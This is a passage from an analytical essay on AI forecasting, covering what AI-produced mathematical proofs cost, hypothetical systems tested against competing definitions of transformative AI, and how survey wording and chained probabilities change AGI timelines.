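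AlphaFold is also a poor example of an expensive system, because a laboratory can look up a structure for free, and running the model on a new protein costs little compared with an experiment. Mathematics offers better evidence of what people get when they spend heavily on a single answer.

### The price of a proof

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, from minor puzzles to questions central to entire fields. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 of them, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems, picked those he considered most significant and difficult. To solve one, an AI model has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a proof-checking language, within 72 hours and for no more than $300.

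Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem and published the results on 1 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one in 15 hours for $218 and the other in 16 hours for $247. The other four models solved none.

Epoch AI then let GPT-6 Astra try again with larger budgets and different software setups. It solved five problems over all its attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000. The table gives the results for those five.

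| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successful attempts cost less than $5,100 in total, so about 98% of the money went on failures. Nobody could have avoided this spending, because it wasn't known in advance which five problems would be solved. Including the failures, each solved problem cost about $44,000, roughly what a university might pay a junior mathematician for several months. But the university couldn't count on the mathematician finding a solution, since experts had failed for decades to solve many of these problems.

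The low score may understate the models' mathematical ability, because they also had to write everything in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture earlier in 2026, its ordinary proof was 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the ordinary proof only cited.

The score also went out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved a combined 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 manuscripts that OpenAI released that month.

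Those manuscripts show how hard it can be to work out what a discovery cost. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI companies announce successes and not failures, and often leave out how many attempts they made and how much computing they used. OpenAI did disclose some of this for its release. It had tried about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and it sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model produced an answer for about 9% of the problems.

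The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. That average seems to cover only the results OpenAI kept. If the model spent as long on each problem it failed to solve, the average would exceed 30 hours per family of results.

### How many of the 722 manuscripts are right

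OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three the next day, after finding a sign error in one that also invalidated two others. It revised another 14. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious.

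Correct results may still be of little interest. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had been checked in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A proof that is cheap to produce can also take experts weeks to understand. One mathematician told a colleague that a manuscript on one of his favourite problems was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

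Even a Lean proof can leave doubts about the paper it comes with. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the one in the paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean proof solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

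The Navier–Stokes solution may also have been far more expensive than the average result. OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to find it and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem allege that OpenAI gained access to their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing, or 15 times the prize for solving the problem. OpenAI denies the allegations.

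That spending is what Moravec predicted for costly machines. Muehlhauser's doubts apply too, because none of these proofs has visibly affected health, income or any of his other measures. But mathematics can take a long time to become useful. Number theory seemed useless for centuries before engineers built modern encryption on it.

### Narrow systems and narrow uses

These proofs all came from systems that can do more than mathematics. GPT-6 Astra is a general model, and Epoch AI happened to give it Erdős problems. When people call such work "expensive and narrow", they are describing how someone used the system.

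The owner of a purpose-built mathematics system has to recover the whole cost of building it from mathematics, whereas the owner of a general model can recover most of the cost of building that model from ordinary customers, so its mathematical work has to pay only for the computing it uses. Anyone who can afford a general model can also switch it from proofs to drug design the next day, as far as its abilities allow.

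In 2016, Karnofsky considered it an open question whether AI would develop through many specialised insights or a few broadly applicable ones. On the first view, the methods for reading scientific papers might have nothing in common with those for designing experiments. On the second, a few advances would lead to rapid progress on many tasks. The mathematical results of 2026 fit the second view better, though specialised systems such as AlphaFold can still lead their fields. If the second view is right, an AI that could transform medicine but do nothing else may never exist, because any AI able to transform medicine would have many other uses.

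### Three imagined systems

Definitions of powerful AI differ most clearly on systems that have some of the desired properties and lack others. Here are three:

- An ageing specialist costs ten billion dollars a year. It designs treatments that slow ageing by a little more than half, and it can't do anything else.
- A cheap assistant attempts nearly all office work for a hundredth of what a person costs. It fails one time in five and can't tell when it has failed.
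- A costly general worker does every job better than the best human experts, for a million dollars an hour.

In the table, the growth threshold is total factor productivity growth of at least three to five times its historical average, and the lifespan threshold is a 36-year increase in world life expectancy.

| Test | Ageing specialist | Cheap assistant | Costly general worker |
|---|---|---|---|
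| Karnofsky's research condition | Only if it can also do the laboratory work and trials | No | Yes, if its discoveries drive a transition |
| Karnofsky's jobs condition | No | No | No |
| Karnofsky's condition on AI-centred technology | No | Possibly, through surveillance | Possibly, through cyberattacks or weapons |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | No | No | No |
| Growth threshold | Unlikely | Possibly | Unlikely until its price falls |
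| Lifespan threshold | Yes, if nearly everyone gets the treatment | Unlikely | Possibly |

Karnofsky's research condition requires AI that can perform all the necessary functions of human scientists without help. An AI specialising in ageing that only designs treatments fails on a strict reading, because people still have to make the treatments and test them on patients. If it could also direct laboratory robots and run trials, it would pass, provided that people came to credit its treatments with a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. Either version fails the jobs condition and the test for HLMI because it does only one kind of work, and fails the condition on AI-centred technology because the treatments it produces are drugs rather than AI.

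Longer lives could enlarge the workforce if people retired later, but the growth threshold concerns output per unit of labour and capital. Healthier workers might produce somewhat more per hour, though probably not enough to triple productivity growth. The treatment would pass the lifespan threshold, because even slowing ageing by half adds about 34 years in the simple model. The full gain would take decades to appear, since someone who starts treatment at 70 already has a 70-year-old's body. The ageing specialist could therefore fail every condition in Karnofsky's longer definition and still meet his short one, if a world of very long lives counts as a comparable transition.

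The cheap assistant easily meets the price in Karnofsky's jobs condition, but a fifth of its results are wrong and someone has to find them, so it can't do the work unaided. It fails the research condition for the same reason. It could work alone on formal proofs, where a program checks the results, but proofs by themselves are unlikely to drive a transition. It also falls short of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to do every task better than people.

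Surveillance can work with a higher error rate. A government that wanted to read a billion private messages might accept a tool that misjudged a fifth of them, and the errors would mostly harm innocent people. Such a tool could meet Karnofsky's condition on AI-centred technology if it changed society enough.

The assistant's effect on growth depends on how long its work takes to check. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI reaches 30% of all work and slightly more than doubles productivity there, which is enough to pass the growth threshold. Suppose people check everything the assistant does and redo the fifth that is wrong. To match that productivity gain, checking and redoing together must take less than half the time people would need to do all the work themselves. Redoing the failures takes 20% of that time, so checking must take less than 30%. Many office tasks might meet this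 limit, but work that is nearly as hard to check as to do would not.

Good medical advice from the assistant could save lives where doctors are scarce. But it couldn't add 36 years to world life expectancy by bringing existing medicine to more people, because even removing every ageing-related disease would add only 17.4 years.

The costly general worker fails HLMI only on price. It also fails the jobs condition, because if employing a person costs $50 an hour, the machine is 20,000 times too expensive. The world's entire annual output would buy about 100 million hours of its work, which is what 50,000 full-time employees work in a year.

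The system can do all the work of scientists, and Karnofsky's research condition doesn't mention cost. But the condition is met only if the AI's invention drives a transition, so somebody has to consider the research worth paying for. Spending 1% of world output, about a trillion dollars, would buy as much research from the system as 500 scientists do in a year. If it were only slightly better than human scientists, hiring people would be much cheaper. It could meet the condition only by making discoveries that people couldn't make, or couldn't make for a very long time, which is also Moravec's argument.

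The worker could reach the lifespan threshold on the same terms, since it could take over the ageing specialist's job. It would reach the growth threshold only if its discoveries spread through the economy fast enough to make up for the fact that it could do almost none of the economy's daily work. That is unlikely until its price falls, which might happen within several years on recent trends. A cyberattack or weapons programme could justify the cost much sooner. A thousand hours would cost a billion dollars, which a large military could afford.

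All three systems fail the test for HLMI, because the first is too narrow, the second isn't good enough and the third is too expensive, but each might meet some other test in the table. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that terms such as HLMI and AGI imply that people should worry mainly about human-like or sufficiently general systems. Someone who watched only for HLMI would have no warning of the system that specialises in ageing.

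### Who controls an expensive system

A high running cost limits how many people can use a system. A village clinic or a small-time fraudster could afford the cheap assistant. Only governments and very large companies could afford a million dollars an hour, so they would choose which problems the costly worker solved.

Whoever pays for a discovery may also decide what others pay to use it. Suppose the treatment that costs $50,000 per patient takes only $500 to make, and the rest of the price is due to a patent. If a company paid for the $10 billion search and sold the treatment to all 100 million people, it would take in $5 trillion and keep about $4.94 trillion after search and manufacturing costs. If a government paid for the search and let anyone make the treatment at cost, the programme would cost $60 billion, or $600 per healthy year.

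The running cost of the AI therefore matters more than its $100 share of each healthy year suggests. If the search costs ten billion dollars, only a few organisations can attempt it, and the first to succeed can charge a high price. More rivals could afford a ten-million-dollar search for a different treatment that does the same thing, and the resulting competition, which lowers the price, could be the main way cheap AI helps patients.

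The owner of a system can also keep its results private. OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, but it has not released the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and first wants to be convinced that it is correct. Their caution is understandable after the errors in the earlier manuscripts, but other experts can't check or build on a proof they haven't seen.

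An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about its October release has asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on private models that scientists can't use, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). The Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

Secrecy is even more valuable in military research. A drug company has to sell its treatment to profit from it, so patients learn that the treatment exists and rivals can study it. A government that discovered a way to break its rivals' encryption would gain most by telling nobody, so the idea that everyone can share knowledge once someone has paid for it doesn't apply to such a discovery.

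A high price has some safety advantages. If only five organisations can run a system, regulators have only those five to inspect, and a criminal can't rent it for a few hours. But inspection does little good if the government that appoints the inspectors is one of the five.

Falling prices would eventually let others run an equally good system, but an advantage gained before then could last much longer than the lead. A company that had the only drug-finding system for two years could get patents that last about 20 years. A government that used a two-year lead to disable its rivals' defences might never lose its advantage.

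## How the chosen definition changes a forecast

Two forecasters who expect exactly the same systems can give dates decades apart if they use different tests for powerful AI, because a system can pass one test and fail another. A single group of experts can also give dates decades apart if the wording of the question changes.

### Every task and every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked them when HLMI would be feasible and, in a separate question, about "full automation of labor", which requires machines that could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people.

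Half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and in 2116 for full automation.

These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Yet the gap exceeded sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. It could be a framing effect, in which people respond differently to the same event described in different words. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question included an assumption that science would continue without major disruption,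 and before answering, only the people asked about full automation had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name an occupation that might be among the last to be automated.

Survey respondents may have thought automation was harder when considering particular jobs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, point out that researchers in the 2016 survey gave a later date for automating AI research than for automating all human tasks, although AI research is one of those tasks. They suspect that people underestimate the difficulty of work whose details they don't know.

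Under the survey's instructions, the question about occupations, like the one about HLMI, concerns feasibility, not adoption. Two other readings would explain a long delay but contradict those instructions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that respondents may have expected society to reserve at least one job for people, which would delay full automation indefinitely. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

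The format of the answers also affected the forecast. Respondents who chose the years themselves put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The 2047 date quoted as the experts' forecast is a blend of the two.

AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026, when the answers were nearly two years old. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the date for HLMI moved earlier to 2042 and the date for full automation to 2098, which still leaves a gap of 56 years. About 10% of the 19,874 invitations led to a response, and the analysis covers 1,580 people. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from.

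AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers about tasks and occupations into one estimate. It also finds that the HLMI dates have received far more publicity than the full-automation dates, so most readers have seen only the more dramatic results. A combined estimate represents both questions more fairly, but it can hide how much the forecast depends on small differences in wording.

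### What other forecasters mean by general AI

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in the eighth wave of its survey. Its definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system is compared with professionals as they performed in 2025, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

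The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the median expected year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same overall probability and a median year of 2047.

The year 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century, so it is easy to misread as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. A person who held all the median views would put the probability of AGI at only 40% by 2050 and 50% by around 2057. A footnote in the Institute's own summary adds to the confusion by defining AGI as AI that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work, with no limit on price.

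When AGI is defined without a price limit, some researchers think it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% said it already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. The sample is small and the respondents are not the LEAP panel, so the difference in results can't all be attributed to the wording.

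The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions on general AI, and both depend on specific tests. For "weakly general AI", one system has to hold a convincing conversation, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the "first general AI system", one system has to pass as human during two hours of questions from people trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well on tests of expert knowledge and programming. A system could pass all these tests without being able to hold any job, and an AI that did most jobs would not settle the first question if nobody had tested it on the game.

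The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called the "automated coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a company developing AGI. Such an AI could arrive while most other work still needed people, and it might matter more than many broader systems if it sped up AI research.

A low standard of quality also brings the forecast date forward. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They counted work as successful if it was of "minimally sufficient quality", a much lower standard than beating a professional at the 90th percentile. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend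 continues, AI will complete most text-based tasks with 88–97% success by 2030.

| Forecast | Breadth | Price | Quality or success rate | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Below human cost | Better than human workers | Not required |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Below human cost | Better than human workers | Not required |
| LEAP's AGI | Nearly all non-physical work | Up to five times human cost | Better than the 90th-percentile professional | On sale, and most panellists agree it exists |
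| Metaculus, weakly general | Four tests | No limit | Pass marks on the tests | Public announcement only |
| Metaculus, first general | Four harder tests, one with a robot | No limit | Pass marks on the tests | Public announcement only |
| AI Futures' automated coder | Coding at one company | A small share of the company's computing power | As productive as its human coders | Not required outside the company |
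| Mertens and colleagues | Most text-based tasks | No limit | Barely adequate work, 88–97% of the time | Not required |

Only Mertens and colleagues' forecast includes a success rate for work. "Better than human workers" could describe a machine that does excellent work on average but occasionally makes a disastrous mistake, so forecasters have to decide whether that machine counts.

The price limits probably account for only a small part of the difference in dates. For a professional who costs $50 an hour, LEAP's definition allows an AI that costs $250, while HLMI requires one that costs less than $50. If prices keep falling by a factor of three to ten each year, that fivefold gap closes in about 8 to 18 months. The breadth and quality requirements can shift the date by decades, because nobody knows how long AI will take to master the last few kinds of work.

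The same forecasters in LEAP gave different dates for different definitions. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, twenty years before the median date for AGI. Superforecasters expected AI to reach the software milestone by 2028.

Definitions can't explain every disagreement, though. LEAP's definition of AGI looks easier to meet than HLMI in most respects, since it excludes physical work and allows both some failures and a higher cost than a person's. Yet LEAP's median date for AGI is later than the 2042 date for HLMI in AI Impacts' latest survey. The two groups may disagree about AI progress, or LEAP's panelists may expect to be slow to agree that AGI has arrived.

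### Forecasting the impact directly

Forecasters can avoid defining AGI by predicting AI's effects. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. It used forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which each level describes how rare an innovation of that importance is.

| Level | Description and example | Experts' average probability | Superforecasters' average probability |
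|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Technology of the century, such as electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium, such as agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Level 7, a "technology of the decade", includes credit cards. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

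Karnofsky's definition refers to the agricultural revolution, so levels 9 and 10 are the closest match to transformative AI. Experts gave these levels a combined probability of 35% by 2040. Their median answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance (25% of 80%) that most of the panel will agree by 2039 that it exists. Some panellists therefore seem to expect an impact as large as agriculture's without AGI as LEAP defines it, or before the panel recognises it.

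The comparison is rough because the probabilities for impact are averages, which a few very confident people can raise, while those for AGI are medians. The scale also depends heavily on judgement, since two people who agree about every fact in 2040 might still disagree about whether AI had become as important as agriculture.

### How ten steps lead to less than 1%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached a much lower probability by using a very demanding definition. They wrote their essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that "can quickly and affordably be trained" to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean such systems must be in use on a large scale by 2043, which is a stronger condition than the word "can" suggests.

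They list ten things that have to happen and estimate the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new work faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
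| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4%.

The essay is more optimistic about AI than this figure suggests. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AI might by then be as intelligent as people, advise governments and write well-cited scientific papers, but still cost too much to run, and they don't count this as transformative. They also set aside dangers that would require an AI to do something only once, such as design a weapon, because the AI's cost and generality would then hardly matter. Both cases might count as transformative under Karnofsky's definition.

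### The step about running costs

The step about price is the least likely. The limit of $25 an hour also has to cover training and, where the work needs one, a robot. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders begin with the human brain, which has about 10¹⁵ connections between neurons, each firing about once a second. Ajeya Cotra had counted each firing as one calculation, or 10¹⁵ a second, and then allowed for ten times as many.

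Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think this estimate is far too low. Researchers needed about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate one real neuron, which suggests multiplying the estimate by 1,000. A real neuron can also fire up to 100 times a second and must do some processing even when it isn't firing, which suggests multiplying by another 100. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore estimate that the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second.

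In 2023, a leading AI chip could do about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, and they assumed that it would cost $2.50 an hour. If *C* is the number of calculations a system needs each second, its hourly cost is

(*C* ÷ 10¹⁵) × $2.50.

A system that needed as much computation as the brain is estimated to use would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. At the recent rate of improvement, chips would deliver about 38 times more computation per dollar after 15 years, reducing the cost to between $6,600 and $66,000 an hour. To reach $25 an hour, the AI would also have to use between 260 and 2,600 times less computation than the brain.

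Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that this is possible, because an AI in a call centre doesn't need a sense of smell or athletic reflexes. But they are very unsure, and give an 80% chance that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and 10,000 times as much. They combine that range with their forecast for chips to get 16%.

Evidence from 2025 suggests that the brain's computation is a poor guide to what some kinds of work cost when AI does them. At Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's prices, $25 buys an hour of computing at 10¹⁶ calculations a second, one ten-thousandth of their lower estimate for the brain. By Ord's figures, GPT-5 costs about $13 for each hour of human work on software tasks that take people 45 minutes. Unless better chips explain most of this low cost, an AI can do this work with far less computation than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute to the brain.

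GPT-5's cost on two-hour tasks was well above the cost limit, and many jobs are much harder to automate than software repair, so GPT-5 is not evidence that an AI could do nearly all work within that limit. A system able to do everything might need much more computation.

Recent price trends make the step look more likely, but how much more depends on which trend continues. Suppose a system that could do nearly all work appeared at the start of 2033 and cost $2.5 million an hour. If its cost fell threefold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms, it would reach about $42 an hour by 2043 and narrowly miss the limit. If its cost fell fivefold a year, it would meet the limit in just over seven years. If its cost fell by only 40% a year, Zhu's estimate for the whole market, it would still be about $15,000 an hour in 2043.

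On the faster trends, a 16% probability for the cost step looks too low if the system appears by the early 2030s. But by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' figures, raising it to 100% would increase the final probability only from 0.4% to 2.5%, so the other conditions in the definition matter more.

| What the forecast requires | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| All ten steps | 0.4% |
| No price limit | 2.5% |
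| No price limit or robots | 4.2% |
| No price limit, robots or large-scale production | 9% |
| No price limit, robots, large-scale production or fast learning | 23% |

These figures are illustrative, since removing one step could change the probability of another. For example, governments might regulate an expensive AI less strictly than a cheap one that threatened everyone's job. Even so, dropping four conditions raises the forecast from less than 1% to well within the contest judges' range, without changing the estimates for the remaining steps.

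### Objections to multiplying probabilities

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps with a 90% chance each give a combined chance of only 35%, and small errors in the same direction compound quickly. If they had overestimated every chance of failure by a factor of two, the correct answer would be about 12%, thirty times their estimate.

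The steps may also be more closely linked than they seem. If two steps each have a 50% chance, both succeed 25% of the time when they are unrelated, but 50% of the time when whatever makes the first succeed also guarantees the second. AI good enough to complete the first two steps might help engineers design cheaper chips and better robots, so a forecaster who imagines today's world with only the algorithms added may set the later probabilities too low.

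Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They say their figures already assume much faster construction of chip factories and power stations than they would otherwise expect. They also point out that success at one step can make later steps harder, since a government that saw a rival close to AGI might start a war. Dependence between steps can therefore raise or lower the overall probability. Still, it is hard to judge how likely a sixth step would be after the first five had succeeded, because nobody has experience of such a world.

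Treating every step as necessary causes a separate problem, because some steps may be avoidable. Fast learning is a requirement because people can take 20 to 30 years to learn a complex job, and an AI that learned at the same speed would miss the deadline. But developers can copy an AI once it has learned a job, and many copies can practise at once and share what they learn. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention this possibility under the same step, but doubt that it would help enough with skills such as baking, where each attempt builds on the last.

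Robots are necessary if "nearly all tasks" includes physical ones, but not for AI that transforms the world through research. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could delay AGI by a few years without preventing it by 2043. Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps gives the probability of one route. If there is a second route, its probability has to be added, minus the chance that both succeed. For example, if the first route has a 0.4% chance and an unrelated second route has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10.4%, almost all of it from the second route.

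### A question with every term fixed

A forecasting question can avoid much of this confusion if its author decides in advance what would count. Here is an example:

"By 31 December 2032, will a single AI system on general sale in the United States do office tasks that take an experienced person eight hours? It must succeed at least 95% of the time in at least 45 of 50 listed occupations, and cost no more than $25 per hour of human work. And will output per hour in American business grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2030 to 2032?"

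Three independent auditors settle the question by majority vote. They choose 20 tasks from each occupation and have the AI attempt each one five times without help. Experienced workers grade the results without knowing who produced them. The price includes the cost of failed attempts. The growth figures are those the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes on 1 July 2033, and the growth threshold is nearly three times the 1.4% average of the decade before 2025.

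Suppose a company has used such a system internally since 2030 and puts it on sale in June 2032. The auditors find that it succeeds 95–98% of the time in 46 of the occupations and costs $22 an hour. Productivity has grown by 4.1% a year. The answer under this definition is yes, but changing one of the definition's terms can make it no.

| Term | Original | Changed to | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
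| Task | Eight hours of work | One month of work | Unknown until the auditors test longer tasks |
| Price | $25 an hour | $10 an hour | No, because the system costs $22 |
| Success rate | 95% | 99% | No, because its best result is 98% |
| Breadth | 45 of 50 office occupations | 45 of 50 occupations, half of them manual | No, because it has no robot body |
| Availability | On general sale | Working inside one company | Yes, and the system was ready two years earlier |
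| Outcome | Productivity grows by 4% a year | AI causes growth of 4% a year | Depends on how much of the growth economists attribute to AI |
| Date | End of 2032 | End of 2031 | No, because it went on sale in June 2032 |
| Judge | Three auditors who run tests | A majority of an expert panel | Depends on whether the panel accepts the tests |

Chance can still affect the answer to this question. An AI with a true success rate of exactly 95% would pass the test in only about six out of ten occupations if its attempts were independent, because chance would push its scores in the others just below the mark. It would almost certainly pass in fewer than 45 occupations. The auditors could test more tasks, but the extra grading would cost money.

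The question also combines a claim about what AI can do with a claim about the economy, so forecasters can give the same probability for different reasons. One person might think the system has a 40% chance of arriving in time and that, if it does, there is a 25% chance that productivity will grow fast enough. Another might put those chances at 12.5% and 80%. Both would answer 10%, but the first expects capable AI to change the economy slowly, while the second doubts that it will arrive in time.
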